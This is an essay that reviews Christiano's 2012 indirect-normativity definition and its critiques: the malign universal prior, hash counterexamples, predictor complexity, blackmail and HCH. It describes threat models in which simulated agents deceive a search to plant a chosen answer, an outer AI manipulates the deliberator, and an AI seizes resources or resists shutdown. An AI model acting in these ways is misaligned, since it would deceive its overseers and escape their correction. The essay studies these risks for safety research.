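*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over every program *p* that prints *x*.

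A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times as much weight, and running time doesn't affect the weight. To predict what follows *x*, the user compares the weights of the possible continuations. Alice's search for the simplest program that fits Bob's recording is a cruder version of this method, in which she keeps only the program with the most weight.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type. Some programs make the prediction by simulating the person, the Earth or our whole universe. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and takes its prediction from their simulation.

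A universe with simple rules can be described in very few bytes. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that eventually produces intelligent life and an instruction for reading out a cell would take about 16 bytes. He puts the reasonable range for such universes at 10 to 1,000 bytes, and thinks the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

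Alice's search might go wrong if one of the programs she tries simulates a universe with very simple physics. After billions of years, its inhabitants understand that physics completely and suspect that somebody is running them as part of a search. They study what such searches are usually for, then arrange for some readable feature of their universe to spell out Bob's recording exactly. Alice finds that the program matches, and for years it answers her questions as Bob would. Eventually she asks it how to score the outer AI, and it gives the answer the inhabitants want her to have.

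A preference for short programs doesn't protect her. As Xu points out, the program's text contains only the rules and the starting pattern. The plan to deceive belongs to the people who evolve when the program runs, so it adds nothing to the program's length. Christiano's 2011 worry about outsiders who simulate the recording of Alice concerned the same weakness in the definition of H, whereas here the weakness is in the searches that H carries out.

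Alice wouldn't have this problem with a laptop. At a trillion steps a second, a laptop would complete about 3 × 10^21 steps in a hundred years. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible 16-byte programs, so it couldn't even start them all. If Alice found the right one by luck, she still couldn't run it for long enough. Simulating a universe the size of the observable one up to its present age takes about 4 × 10^97 steps, even at one step per atom per second. An unbounded computer would finish that run, and Alice couldn't tell from the result that there were people in it.

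Not every use of the computer exposes the deliberator to this risk. Factoring a number is safe, because numbers contain no agents and she can check the answer. But when she searches for a program that simulates Bob, she can check candidates only against what Bob has already done. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from a very similar case, in which people use a predictor to learn what a human will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

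In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants could never learn how to influence the result. The machine writes its output on a separate tape, and nothing on that tape affects their world, so they can't observe it. For a small machine with ten internal states, he counted 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities (about 10^38), and the inhabitants have no evidence favouring one over another.

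Christiano replied that the inhabitants of a simulated universe don't need to find the right way of reading it out. Most ways produce garbage, which they can ignore, and they can write for many of the others at once. They could, for example, control the highest-energy events in their universe or write the message in star-sized clumps of matter. Even a civilisation with only a 1% chance of making the attempt would lose only about seven bits of weight. Cohen answered that sensible agents don't act on such wild guesses. But Christiano's comparison with the honest programs is hard to rebut. A program that simulates our universe and reads off one particular camera on Earth also needs a complicated rule, and nobody designed the camera to be easy to find.

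The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anybody who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute. But those people need results without a long wait, so their substitutes favour fast programs and would give little weight to the slow program that simulates the inhabitants' universe.

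This defence works better for us than for Alice, who never has to wait. Even if she did penalise slow programs, a mild penalty would hardly help. If she halved a program's weight each time its running time doubled, the penalty for the universe that takes 4 × 10^97 steps would be about 324 bits, or roughly 40 bytes, compared with the million bytes in Xu's estimate.

nostalgebraist also pointed out that inhabitants who simulate a search that includes their own universe will always lag behind it. This does apply to Alice, who must give every program in her search a step limit. A program can't simulate her whole search, with itself inside, and still finish within the limit. One commenter replied that it needn't. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess how ministers decide whom to trust, without cloning the government and hiring ten clones of the experts. nostalgebraist doubted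 that approximations of this kind hold up when the system refers to itself. Defenders of the 2012 definition are badly placed to press the point, though. The definition works only if the outer AI can reason well about a deliberation that it has no hope of running, and if it can, perhaps the inhabitants of Alice's programs can too.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, previously a sceptic, explained why he now partly accepted the argument. Under the universal prior, observations might come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to pick out an observer on an inhabited planet. A civilisation that wants to influence decisions looks only where somebody makes them, so a program that simulates it can omit part of that description. Wyeth was unsure whether this shortens the program by more bits than are needed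 to describe the civilisation's own universe. That universe would also have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes. He guessed that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

A commenter under Wyeth's post preferred a search with limits on both program length and running time. Its total excess error, compared with any honest program within those limits, is at most that program's length in bits. This guarantee is much more reassuring for a weather forecast than for Alice, who has one question that matters. If the honest Bob takes up a gigabyte, the guarantee allows eight billion bits of error, and a confident wrong answer to that question might use only twenty. Another commenter thought such guarantees were useless against a predictor with goals of its own and offered perhaps $400 for a post showing otherwise.

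David Matolcsi thinks the search over programs isn't essential. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines an honest superintelligent adviser that people consult about whether to go to war with aliens. The ordinary evidence favours war, but the adviser considers whether it is more likely than not to be in a simulation. If so, its best prediction depends on what the people running the simulation choose to show it. If Matolcsi is right, limiting Alice to a laptop protects her only because a laptop can't run such a clever adviser.

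Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), an essay on which kinds of reasoning deserve trust, takes these arguments as evidence that the choice of programming language matters, since a universe that is short to describe in one language may be long to describe in another. A commenter on the essay added that logical reasoning can be dangerous in the same way if it includes working out what hostile agents would say. He recommended keeping such thoughts away from anything they might influence. Alice could try this by letting only an isolated copy of herself read the output of a program she distrusts.

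The argument remains unsettled. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page that Demski edited in February 2026, lists ten posts, including defences and attacks. Nobody has found one of these universes or shown that none would win. Alice gets only one attempt, so she would be wise to avoid searching through all programs. She would then lose the method Christiano had in mind for finding colleagues, and her caution would come too late to protect the definition of H, which depends on the same kind of search.

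### Failures that people can name in advance

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argued from failures of this kind that indirect normativity can't be the definition of human values, because we already know how it could fail. His examples included social pressures that go bad, ideal environments that twist people in unforeseen ways, and "siren worlds", which look wonderful because they were selected for that. He argued that we can describe these failures from outside and can say that certain precautions would probably prevent them.

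One reply in the same thread was that the people inside the deliberation can describe the failures too. They can seal off parts of the process and examine them from outside, just as we do, so a failure won't occur if someone can anticipate it and noticing it is enough to fix it. Armstrong called this an "almost fully general counterargument", because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He doubted that other people would think of some of the problems he had thought of, at least before they had altered their own minds. Adding many more people would bring in more ideas, but it would also make collective failure more likely.

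Armstrong is right about the word "definition". If human values were whatever the deliberation produced, no result could be mistaken, yet we can imagine mistaken results. But Christiano claimed only that his goal was not obviously terrible, and a goal can be safe enough to give to an AI without being what "good" means. For that purpose, the reply is sound for errors that leave Alice able and willing to correct them, such as a poor choice of colleagues. It fails if the terminal hangs or if what everybody cares about slowly changes, because nobody would then be both able and willing to correct the problem.

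Another participant thought that people needed to work out only a critical set of considerations beforehand, and that the deliberators could work out the rest from those. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of human values would settle some of those considerations directly. When someone asked why people today should be in a better position than their successors, he answered that we understand the pressures on ourselves better than those on simulated people, and that we agree more with our own values than with whatever theirs might become. The designers can easily do some of the preparation by putting every known objection into the library on Alice's computer and asking her to read them before she runs anything.

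## Objections that no AI could safely act on the definition

Suppose Alice stays sane, builds a wise community, runs nothing dangerous and enters exactly the number we would want. The outer AI still has to decide what to do now, and nobody will ever tell it the number. It can't run the deliberation itself, because much of what Alice does in her first week would take more computation than the physical universe could supply. So it has to act on its beliefs about U, the number Alice enters. Several critics doubted that those beliefs would be any good, or that the AI would form them before it had done a lot of damage.

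### Acting on beliefs about the number

Christiano answered that the AI can have well-founded beliefs about U without knowing its exact form. If the AI can carry out any reasoning that we can, it will avoid whatever we expect U to condemn. For example, we can be confident that Alice would not think for centuries and then enter a high number for a world full of torture. Such an AI should be confident of this too, so it won't torture anybody.

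U is a mathematical fact that nobody has worked out, like a far-off digit of pi. Philosophers call uncertainty about such facts logical uncertainty. The AI assigns probabilities to the numbers Alice might enter and takes the action with the highest expected number. It doesn't need to know whether she would enter 0.83 or 0.87, as long as it can usually tell which of two actions she would prefer.

In the post that Arbital reproduces, Christiano applied the same idea to the AI's methods as well as its goal. An AI that maximises expected utility needs a set of possible worlds, probabilities for them, and a rule for what would follow from each action, and philosophers disagree about all of these. He suggested having the idealised reflection judge actions directly:

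*U′*(*a*) = how good I would judge the action *a* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The designers could then leave the disputed questions to the reflection, and the AI would behave sensibly in the meantime because it would be unsure what the reflection would conclude. Christiano admitted that this feels like a cheat. He thought it avoids the danger of committing to a mistaken philosophical theory, but said it doesn't make the AI's calculations easier. Whatever the theory, a successful AI must be able to estimate quantities like these.

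In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, Christiano said the AI only has to realise roughly what is going on in the definition, perhaps by noticing that it can learn how the deliberation would go by watching people or asking them. But he had doubts about what he called the "sketchy part", where the AI has to draw conclusions about mathematics from observing the physical world.

People use a physical object as evidence about mathematics whenever they rely on a calculator's display for a product they haven't worked out themselves. Alice is evidence about H, the mathematical model of her, in much the same way. To recognise this, the AI has to assume, as the universal prior does, that its surroundings are the kind of thing a fairly short program would produce. What Alice does in the laboratory is then evidence about H, the short program that reproduces her behaviour. Christiano expected a proper version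 of updateless decision theory to handle this step. If it couldn't, he thought, researchers would have to face the same difficulties anyway.

### Hiding the person behind a hash

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, found a counterexample to the claim that the AI can carry out any reasoning we can. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a random-looking string. A file's hash is quick to compute, but nobody knows a way to recover the file from its hash that is much better than trying one file after another.

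In Christiano's definition, the recording of Alice's brain appears as plain data. Wei Dai replaced the recording with its hash and added an instruction at the start to search through all possible files until one has this hash, then continue as before. No real computer could finish the search, but nobody has to run it. The hash has to be long enough that no other file shares it. A common 256-bit hash is too short, because there are vastly more files of a few gigabytes than 256-bit strings. A hash slightly longer than the recording would almost certainly be enough.

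The search finds the original recording, so H is the same model of Alice and U is the same number. We can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because we know whose recording was hashed. An AI given only the formal definition has the hash but not the recording, so it can't reach this conclusion unless it breaks the hash. Wei Dai concluded that designers can't safely assume the AI will share our reasoning about U, even if it is very good at logic.

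Christiano had a fallback for an AI that couldn't do the reasoning itself. It might at least recognise that people are good at predicting one another and borrow their models, either by imitating how people think about people or by asking them. Wei Dai objected to both. To imitate human reasoning, the AI first needs a usable model of a human. He had no strong argument that it couldn't get one from the plain recording, but he found that implausible for an AI that started with computing power within, say, a hundred times what is needed to emulate a brain. He also couldn't see what the AI would ask. It might ask whether U condemns torture, but we don't know how to define torture formally, so he didn't see how we would answer.

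The counterexample correctly shows that the AI can't rely on the definition alone, but we don't rely on it alone either. We believe that the person whose brain was scanned dislikes torture because we know that the scans came from Alice and that Alice is a fairly decent person. Nobody deduced this from the gigabytes of scans, so the hash hides only information we weren't using. An AI that read the laboratory's notes would be in much the same position as us, and if the laboratory still had the recording, the AI could hash it and confirm the match within a minute or so. The AI would still need to take the step Christiano found sketchy, which is to treat notes in a laboratory as evidence about a mathematical object. An AI that refuses to do this will never connect the string with Alice.

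Wei Dai's objections to borrowing and asking are less convincing today, because they assume an AI that knows logic but has to learn about people from scratch. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, and such a model can describe what most people think of torture without seeing a brain scan or a formal definition. One proposal in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* starts from AI agents that faithfully simulate leading researchers for short stretches of work. Assuming that the simulations are faithful is optimistic, but starting from such agents would have made no sense for the AI that Wei Dai had in mind.

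Knowing people as they are is far from enough for the AI to work out U. It can learn what people think of torture from the many texts on the subject, but no text records what a thousand copies of Alice would conclude after a century in a cottage. The AI could rule out the worst worlds and still have little idea which of the remaining ones she would prefer. In 2021, Christiano himself granted that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition.

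### Which goals an AI can predict well enough

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, raised a more technical doubt in a later discussion with Christiano. She considered predicting very long human deliberation well worth exploring, but thought exact predictions might be infeasible. She also found it hard to say what would count as a valid approximate prediction unless the designers had already specified the goal in some other way.

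A program that predicts what Alice types could get 99.99% of the characters right and still get her final answer wrong, because that answer is only a few characters long. If the program prints 0.1 where she would have typed 0.9, an AI that trusts it will work toward the wrong world. Another program might stop Alice after a week and use the number she would have given then. The designers can't say which approximation is better unless they know which errors matter, and they set up the deliberation partly because they don't know this.

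Christiano agreed that exact predictions were infeasible. He would build a system that maximises U given its uncertainty about U, so it wouldn't have to treat any single prediction as true. An AI that thinks 0.9 and 0.1 equally likely takes both into account. This seems a good answer to what the AI should aim at, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI's probabilities will be worth acting on. Kosoy had an argument about that too.

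Her argument uses complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There are efficient algorithms for sorting a list of names, but not for finding the best move in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board, because the time needed grows exponentially with *n*.

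Kosoy was studying what she called optimal predictors, which are efficient algorithms that estimate the answers to some kind of question about as well as any efficient algorithm could. Every function has an optimal predictor, but in general it needs "advice", extra information that somebody has to supply beforehand. Working out the advice can take as much computation as computing the function itself. So an AI with an arbitrarily complicated goal could exist in principle, but nobody could build it with reasonable resources.

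Some classes of problems need no advice. The most notable is the class of problems Kosoy calls generatable, for which it is easy to produce questions and answers together, even if answering a given question is hard. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a thousand-digit number, but it is easy to multiply two large primes and record the product as the question and the primes as the answer. A learning system can train on any number of these pairs. It may still be bad at factoring afterwards, as Christiano pointed out about such problems in general, because the best efficient predictor need not be accurate.

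Nobody knows how to make such training pairs for deliberations like Alice's. Each pair would be another deliberation of the same kind and its result, and the obvious way to get the result is to run the whole deliberation. Kosoy said that, from the AI's point of view, the deliberation is an arbitrary program that prints a string of bits and takes far too much computation to run.

Kosoy considered one possible solution. Let *T* be the number of steps the simulation takes. *T* is enormous, but the instruction "run this program for *T* steps" is short, because *T* can be written in relatively few digits. Suppose there were an optimal predictor, without advice, for the class EXP, which contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, including chess on large boards. The computation needed to predict the simulation would then depend on some power of the number of digits in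 *T*, not on *T* itself. If *T* is 10^100, it has 333 binary digits, and the cube of 333 is about 37 million. Kosoy thought it unlikely that any such predictor exists. A predictor for a smaller class might be enough if the simulation had some known structure to exploit, but she saw none in Christiano's construction.

Belonging to an easy complexity class doesn't make a goal practical either. Complexity classes describe only how the computation required grows with the size *n* of the problem, so a problem that takes *n*² steps plus a fixed 10^100 still counts as easy. An AI with such a goal could in theory keep improving itself without limit, but it would take an infeasibly long time to become useful.

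Christiano replied that people already pursue goals like this. A woman could decide to promote whatever some very elaborate process of reflection would recommend. She couldn't simulate the process, and no short proof would tell her much about its result, but she could do her best. In the meantime, she could stay alive and earn money as competently as anybody else. Kosoy doubted that people can do this for arbitrary goals. She argued that our intuition about whether a mathematical statement is true comes from experience with statements that have short proofs. A learner trained on randomly generated proofs would become good at judging statements of that kind and would do very badly on statements without short proofs.

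Christiano accepted that nobody could get an optimal predictor for a goal of this kind. He thought an AI that tried its best would be good enough, because it would need to be very competent only at nearer problems, such as gathering resources, where it can see how well it is doing. The human example supports him. But gathering resources is useful for almost any goal, good or bad, so an AI that is excellent at it and vague about everything else is close to what the critics feared.

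Kosoy's alternative was to leave out the deliberation and infer a utility function from the person's behaviour. The AI would look for the utility function that the person could most reasonably be described as pursuing intelligently. Designers could make training examples by inventing agents with known goals and recording what they do, so the problem seemed likely to be generatable. Christiano objected that the AI would have to be unable to tell the invented agents from human beings. An AI can check that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve them the way people do, so the invented agents would have to solve them too, and do everything else people do that is easier to check than to do. He expected people to build powerful AI before they could simulate anything so human.

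He also thought her approach wouldn't escape the original difficulty. Even with a complete description of a utility function, an AI may be unable to tell how well a given action scores. He gave the example of someone who strongly objects to messages with other messages hidden inside them. The rule is clear, but if the hiding is good enough, nobody can tell these messages from harmless random ones.

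Kosoy and Christiano agreed that a goal like Christiano's, defined by a process that takes too much computation to run, would be hard to give to an AI with any known technique. Developers train AI systems by scoring their actions, and nobody can score an action against U. Kosoy suspected that training an AI to pursue arbitrary goals written in symbols was impossible for basic reasons of complexity. Christiano was less sure, but said that such methods should be "at best plan B", for use if methods with more direct feedback failed. Even if a language model had a good understanding of Alice, developers would still need some other way to give it a goal based on the number she enters.

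### Influence on the deliberator

An AI that could reason about Alice very well would pose a different danger, because it could manipulate her. If Alice watches a simulation of the outer AI before she enters her number, the real AI can choose what she sees. It could spend its first year doing good works or composing a speech that would persuade her to enter a 1. One participant in the 2012 discussion feared that the AI would use this influence to get an answer that was easy to satisfy. On further thought, he called this problem a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of answer the deliberator was supposed to give.

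The reply was that the AI couldn't influence the deliberation, because the deliberation would take no input. Researchers sometimes talk of "boxing" an AI, which means keeping it from affecting the world outside. Here the designers would do the reverse and keep the outer AI out of the deliberation. Alice could still let the AI in by running a copy of it on her computer, but she has to avoid running dangerous AIs anyway. The participant who had raised the worry accepted this.

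Christiano agreed only about the early stages. Once the deliberators are powerful enough, he said, they let the AI into the deliberation, because that is how they control it. If nothing in the deliberation ever referred to the outer AI, the AI's actions could not change U.

Another participant tried to let the outer AI affect the utility value, as it must, without letting it affect the people who prepare the definition of that value. Alice could write a program that simulates the outer AI and scores the result, then type that her final answer is whatever the program prints. If she leaves without looking at the output, the AI can still affect the score, but she has already finished and can't be influenced by it. However, she then has to get the scoring program right without seeing it applied to the real case. If she looks first, she can correct a bad score, but a persuasive AI can also talk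 her out of a good one.

One reading of Christiano's position in the same discussion was that this separation is a useful precaution, which the deliberators might drop or change once they had learned enough theory to model the outer AI safely. That seems reasonable for a community with centuries to study the subject, but the community has to decide for itself when it knows enough, and the outer AI would benefit if it decided too early.

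The deliberation might also influence the outer AI. The participant who worried about specifying the unbounded computer added that it must not "hack its way out of the hypothetical" when the outer AI thought about it. An AI that tries to predict Alice may have to consider the programs she runs in some detail, and one of those might be a dangerous AI with a persuasive message. The no-input rule does not prevent this, because it blocks only influence on the deliberation.

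### The blackmail argument of 2013

In 2013 a LessWrong member announced a new argument against Christiano's definition, which he called X. He had discussed it with Christiano, who agreed that it was serious. He withheld the details because X drew on "basilisks", the site's word for ideas that might harm the people who understand them, and Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had banned the topic. The member said that readers who knew the definition, updateless decision theory and the best-known basilisk could work X out in a few minutes. He asked Yudkowsky to reconsider the secrecy, arguing that without it somebody might have found the problem sooner.

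Yudkowsky didn't think Christiano's approach was on the right track, but he wasn't impressed by the announcement. He said he couldn't tell which of several possible problems the author meant, and that it was very probably either no problem or one he had thought of years before. He added that a distant attacker can use blackmail to take control of an AI whose designers haven't prepared for it, and that this risk isn't specific to indirect normativity. He said it applies to any AI that follows updateless decision theory or a close relative of it, and also to an AI that considers only the direct effects of its actions, if it meets agents who can credibly commit to a threat.

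As a remedy, Yudkowsky wanted a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable situation in which making threats gains nothing because the targets reliably refuse to give in. Nobody knew how to describe one mathematically. He said that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was working on it in workshops, and that he knew of nothing else useful that anyone could do.

Some participants doubted that blackmail was a separate subject. One said he couldn't distinguish it from ordinary bargaining against a stronger opponent, which it is sensible to avoid until one has learned how to bargain. He thought that researchers inside a hypothetical deliberation could notice the danger as easily as we can and refuse to bargain until they were ready. He worried more about the outer AI, which might lose a bargain of its own and in effect give up on the goal its designers had set.

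People who haven't seen the withheld argument can't give it much weight, although Christiano's agreement is some evidence that it had force. Yudkowsky's point doesn't resolve the problem for the 2012 definition, because a weakness that many designs share is still a weakness in this one. It could also be worse here than in other designs, since both the outer AI and the deliberator have to reason about agents they never meet.

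### A research team that runs for a fixed time

Another participant in the 2012 discussion suggested a simpler plan. The designers specify a program containing an emulated research team and its surroundings, and they choose a number of steps, N. The team's job is to design a safe AI. The designers also build a first AI, whose goal is to put the world under the control of whatever program the team has produced after N steps. That program then replaces the first AI.

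This removes some of the earlier difficulties. The team can't hang the computer permanently, because the simulation stops at step N. The designers also don't have to say what kind of thing a human value is, because the team can decide that. The participant wanted the designers to keep the simulated surroundings fairly plain and concentrate on safeguards, such as ways to stop the team from building a dangerous AI by accident. But the designers do have to understand from the start how the first AI uses the team's output, since they may have no chance to correct it later.

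Christiano said the same line of thought had led him to his own definition, which he regarded as the default way to carry out such a plan. But he found it hard to define an AI that "yields control", let alone imagine one existing. The participant couldn't say how to build one either, but still counted the plan as the third that might plausibly succeed, after solving the whole problem of a safe AI directly and making sure a careful project came first when brain emulation arrived.

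He acknowledged that the AI has no human values to guide it until the N steps are complete. It needs computers and energy to finish the simulation, and it has no particular reason to leave people alive while it collects them. The plan might destroy the existing human world and then leave what remained under the control of a wise and kind successor.

The same participant coined the general term "eventually-Friendly AI" ("Friendly" is the community's word for an AI that shares human values). Such an AI has the correct goal, but the definition is so complicated that for a long time the AI has little idea what the goal requires. In the meantime it pursues things that are useful for nearly any goal, perhaps at the expense of what it will later find it values. He feared that an AI given Christiano's definition might never get past this stage. If working out U takes more computation than the universe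 allows, the AI could use up the universe in the attempt and produce nothing of value.

Another participant wasn't very worried about this. He argued that an AI clever enough to work out that it should take over our world for Alice's sake could probably also work out that it shouldn't destroy the world in the process. He was more worried that an AI with realistic computing power would never manage to do anything.

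His argument is fairly strong for an AI that acts on its best guess about Alice. Such an AI has to think it only modestly likely that she would object to everyone's death, and sparing people would use very little of its resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that needed energy for its computers could leave our share alone and lose almost nothing. Killing people is also hard to undo, so an AI that is unsure whether it would be a terrible mistake has a good reason to wait. But the argument doesn't apply to an AI whose only goal is to complete N steps, whatever the team would say about its methods. The designers would have to build the AI to give weight to the team's likely verdict from the start, and the AI would then have to predict that verdict reasonably well, which is the issue Wei Dai and Kosoy raised.

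Participants also disagreed about whether the problem was specific to Christiano's definition. One argument was that any AI with a sufficiently complicated goal, including coherent extrapolated volition, would begin with a lot of uncertainty about what it wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined that term, replied that designers who really understood human values would have put some of that understanding into the AI before switching it on, and that this might be enough to prevent the carnage. Designers using Christiano's definition would give the AI only a recording and a rule.

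Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* classed Christiano's definition with designs in which the AI solves philosophical problems by a method that its makers don't understand. Such designs are hard to test, and they seem to require an AI to reach superhuman power before it can solve the philosophical problems whose answers are supposed to guide its use of that power. A weak version would make poor guesses about Alice, and its makers would learn little from them about how a strong version would behave. A strong version with a mistake in it might be impossible to switch off. If the makers understood how their AI did philosophy, they could raise its power slowly and check that its answers improved.

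The proposal in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* resembles the N-step plan, but it extends the time in stages and actually runs its simulations. The first agent simulates Yudkowsky working for three months and uses that time to build a simulator of him that is good for six months. That simulator builds one good for a year, and so on up to many decades. Eight doublings would reach 64 years. Researchers can learn something before any AI becomes superhuman, because they can compare the first agent's work with what the real Yudkowsky does in three months. They can't check the last agent this way, so they would have to trust that it still resembled him after eight rounds of copying.

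## HCH: copies of the person instead of a computer

After 2012, Christiano worked out another kind of definition, in which nobody thinks for more than a few days at a time. The person still gets unlimited help, but from copies of themselves, each of whom can call on further copies.

### Considered judgment

Christiano described the idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Suppose Alice finds a question in a file on her computer and has a few days to write an answer. She may write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. She also has an oracle. If she sends it a different question, it immediately returns her considered judgment, which is the answer she would have written if she had started from that question and spent the same few days on it with the same oracle.

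The definition is circular, but it can still be precise. Let *J* be any function that takes a question and returns an answer, and let R(*Q*, *J*) be what Alice writes in reply to *Q* when *J* is her oracle. Then *J* is her considered judgment if

*J*(*Q*) = R(*Q*, *J*) for every question *Q*.

In other words, when Alice works on a question with the oracle's help, she reaches the answer the oracle would have given. Mathematicians call such a *J* a fixed point. Christiano limited questions and answers to files of a gigabyte, so a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees at least one fixed point if the oracle may answer at random. The oracle needs randomness for questions like "What is the opposite of the oracle's answer to this question?" Alice would contradict an oracle that always said yes or always said no, but her answers would match those of an oracle that said yes half the time.

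His clearest example is chess. To find out whether white can force a win, Alice lists white's legal moves and asks the oracle, for each one, whether white wins from the resulting position. If any reply is yes, she answers yes. When she gets a position that is already checkmate, she reads off the result. Her answer is right if the answers one move later are right, so correct results carry back from the end of the game to the beginning, and Alice can judge chess perfectly while looking only one move ahead. She has to watch for games that repeat, because a loop of questions never reaches a checkmate, and any answer to those questions would be consistent.

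Christiano saw a reason to doubt that this works for harder subjects. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't know what to ask. A much wiser being might think the same of Alice. But he thought there was a good chance that adults can avoid this problem, since they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have a few days to use the reply.

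One explanation of his views supports this with a series of guesses. Someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic might prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. If each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work take 100 times as long, someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. But the factor of 100 is only a guess, and below some level no amount of time may be enough, as with the four-year-old.

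In January 2016, Christiano described the idea more briefly in *Humans consulting HCH* and named it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person can consult a machine that perfectly imitates what the person would answer, and the imitated person can consult the machine too. He called HCH his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though also a "pretty problematic" one.

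HCH answers questions and doesn't itself produce a utility value. The simplest way to get a goal from it is to build a machine that does whatever HCH would answer if asked, "What should the machine do?"

### A tree of Alices

Suppose the question is whether people today should accept being poorer so that people in 200 years can be richer. Each copy of Alice has eight hours and may ask ten questions. Part of the result might look like this:

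```
Should we accept being poorer so that people in 200 years are richer?
├── How large are the gains and losses in realistic cases?
│   ├── How much did incomes grow over the last 200 years?
│   └── (9 more questions)
├── Do people who don't exist yet have claims on us?
│   ├── What is the best argument that they don't?
│   │   ├── Does that argument also excuse burying toxic waste?
│   │   └── (9 more questions)
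│   └── (9 more questions)
└── (8 more questions)
```

The amount of thought grows quickly with the number of levels.

| Levels, including the top Alice | Copies | Hours of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 88 |
| 3 | 111 | 888 |
| 10 | 1,111,111,111 | about 8.9 billion |

Ten levels amount to more than four million years of full-time work. The top Alice still finishes by the evening, because the definition assumes that each reply arrives as soon as she asks. She sees only her own question and ten replies, so she may never learn that any of the copies thought about toxic waste.

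HCH itself has no bottom level, so the copies have to choose to stop asking. One commenter pointed out that if Alice always passed her question on unchanged, every copy would do the same and none would do any work. Other commenters suggested that she answer easy questions herself and ask the machine only questions smaller than her own in some definite sense.

Somebody asked Christiano what ten levels could achieve if each person had ten questions and a day. He guessed that they could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, assuming that messages could contain pointers to larger amounts of data. He said that most people were less optimistic. The questioner objected that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. This is a real difficulty, because nobody in the tree ever has more than a day. No single copy will have learned calculus, so if the tree masters it, the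 knowledge has to be in the messages and in how the copies divide the work.

### What changes from 2012

HCH gives Alice copies of herself at the start, so she no longer has to search through programs to find them. However, the designers may still need such a search to define a copy of Alice.

Each copy starts fresh and works for only a day, rather than spending a century in a cottage, so she has little time to go mad or slowly change what she cares about. But the long deliberation still takes place through the messages between copies, and its conclusions could drift even if no single copy changes her mind.

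The biggest practical gain is that people can observe a day of Alice's work. Designers could record the real Alice answering thousands of questions, with a day for each, to supply the training examples that Vanessa Kosoy found missing from the 2012 definition.

Christiano described how a very good predictor could use such recordings to replace the oracle. Most of the time, the system answers a question by predicting what Alice would write. One time in a hundred, it also gives a training question to the real Alice, who spends a few days on it with the predictor as her oracle. Her answer then goes into the log that the predictor learns from. If the predictor is always right about her, its answers satisfy the equation for *J*, even though nobody has run a tree.

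He explained a flaw in his first version of this scheme. That version picked its training questions at random from all possible files, nearly all of which are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that anybody cares about. Alice might also behave strangely if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method. He therefore changed the scheme to draw its training questions from the kinds that come up when the system is in use.

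In the 2016 post, Christiano called this sort of system HCHᴾ, where P is the predictor. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. It can't be more capable than P, and he didn't know whether it would be as capable. HCHᴾ also differs from P's prediction of what the ideal HCH would say. That prediction would probably be better, but nobody could check it against an example.

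### Short messages and pointers

The copies' power depends on what they can send one another. Ought, a research organisation that tested whether people can divide up thinking in this way, compared the possibilities in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, using workers with fifteen minutes each. In weak HCH, the copies exchange only messages short enough to read. For example, a worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask other workers for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then add the results to 5,019 and return 1,761,669. Each message she sends or receives fits on a line.

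These workers couldn't sort a list of a million names, because nobody could read the question in fifteen minutes. In strong HCH, a message may contain pointers, labels that stand for data of any size. The first worker, asked to "Sort list #1", can ask one copy to sort the first half of #1 and another to sort the second half, without reading any names. Any copy can open a pointer to see a little of the data. A book, for example, might appear as a few sentences followed by a pointer to the rest. Strong HCH also lets a copy send follow-up questions to a copy she consulted earlier, so she doesn't have to start again with a new one.

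### How much the tree can compute

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worked out which problems various schemes could solve in principle. He assumed that the person can reliably solve any problem in P, the class of efficiently solvable problems. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes a perfectly trained model give the right answer. Perfectly training an AI to imitate a person who can consult that AI leads to HCH.

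| Class | Which problems it contains | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Some program solves them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. | Imitation of a person without help |
| PSPACE | Some program solves them with an amount of memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. | Weak HCH, in Hubinger's proof |
| EXP | Some program solves them in a time that grows no faster than an exponential of such a power. | Weak HCH, in a later proof |
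| R | Some program always stops with the right answer, after any finite amount of time and memory. | Strong HCH |

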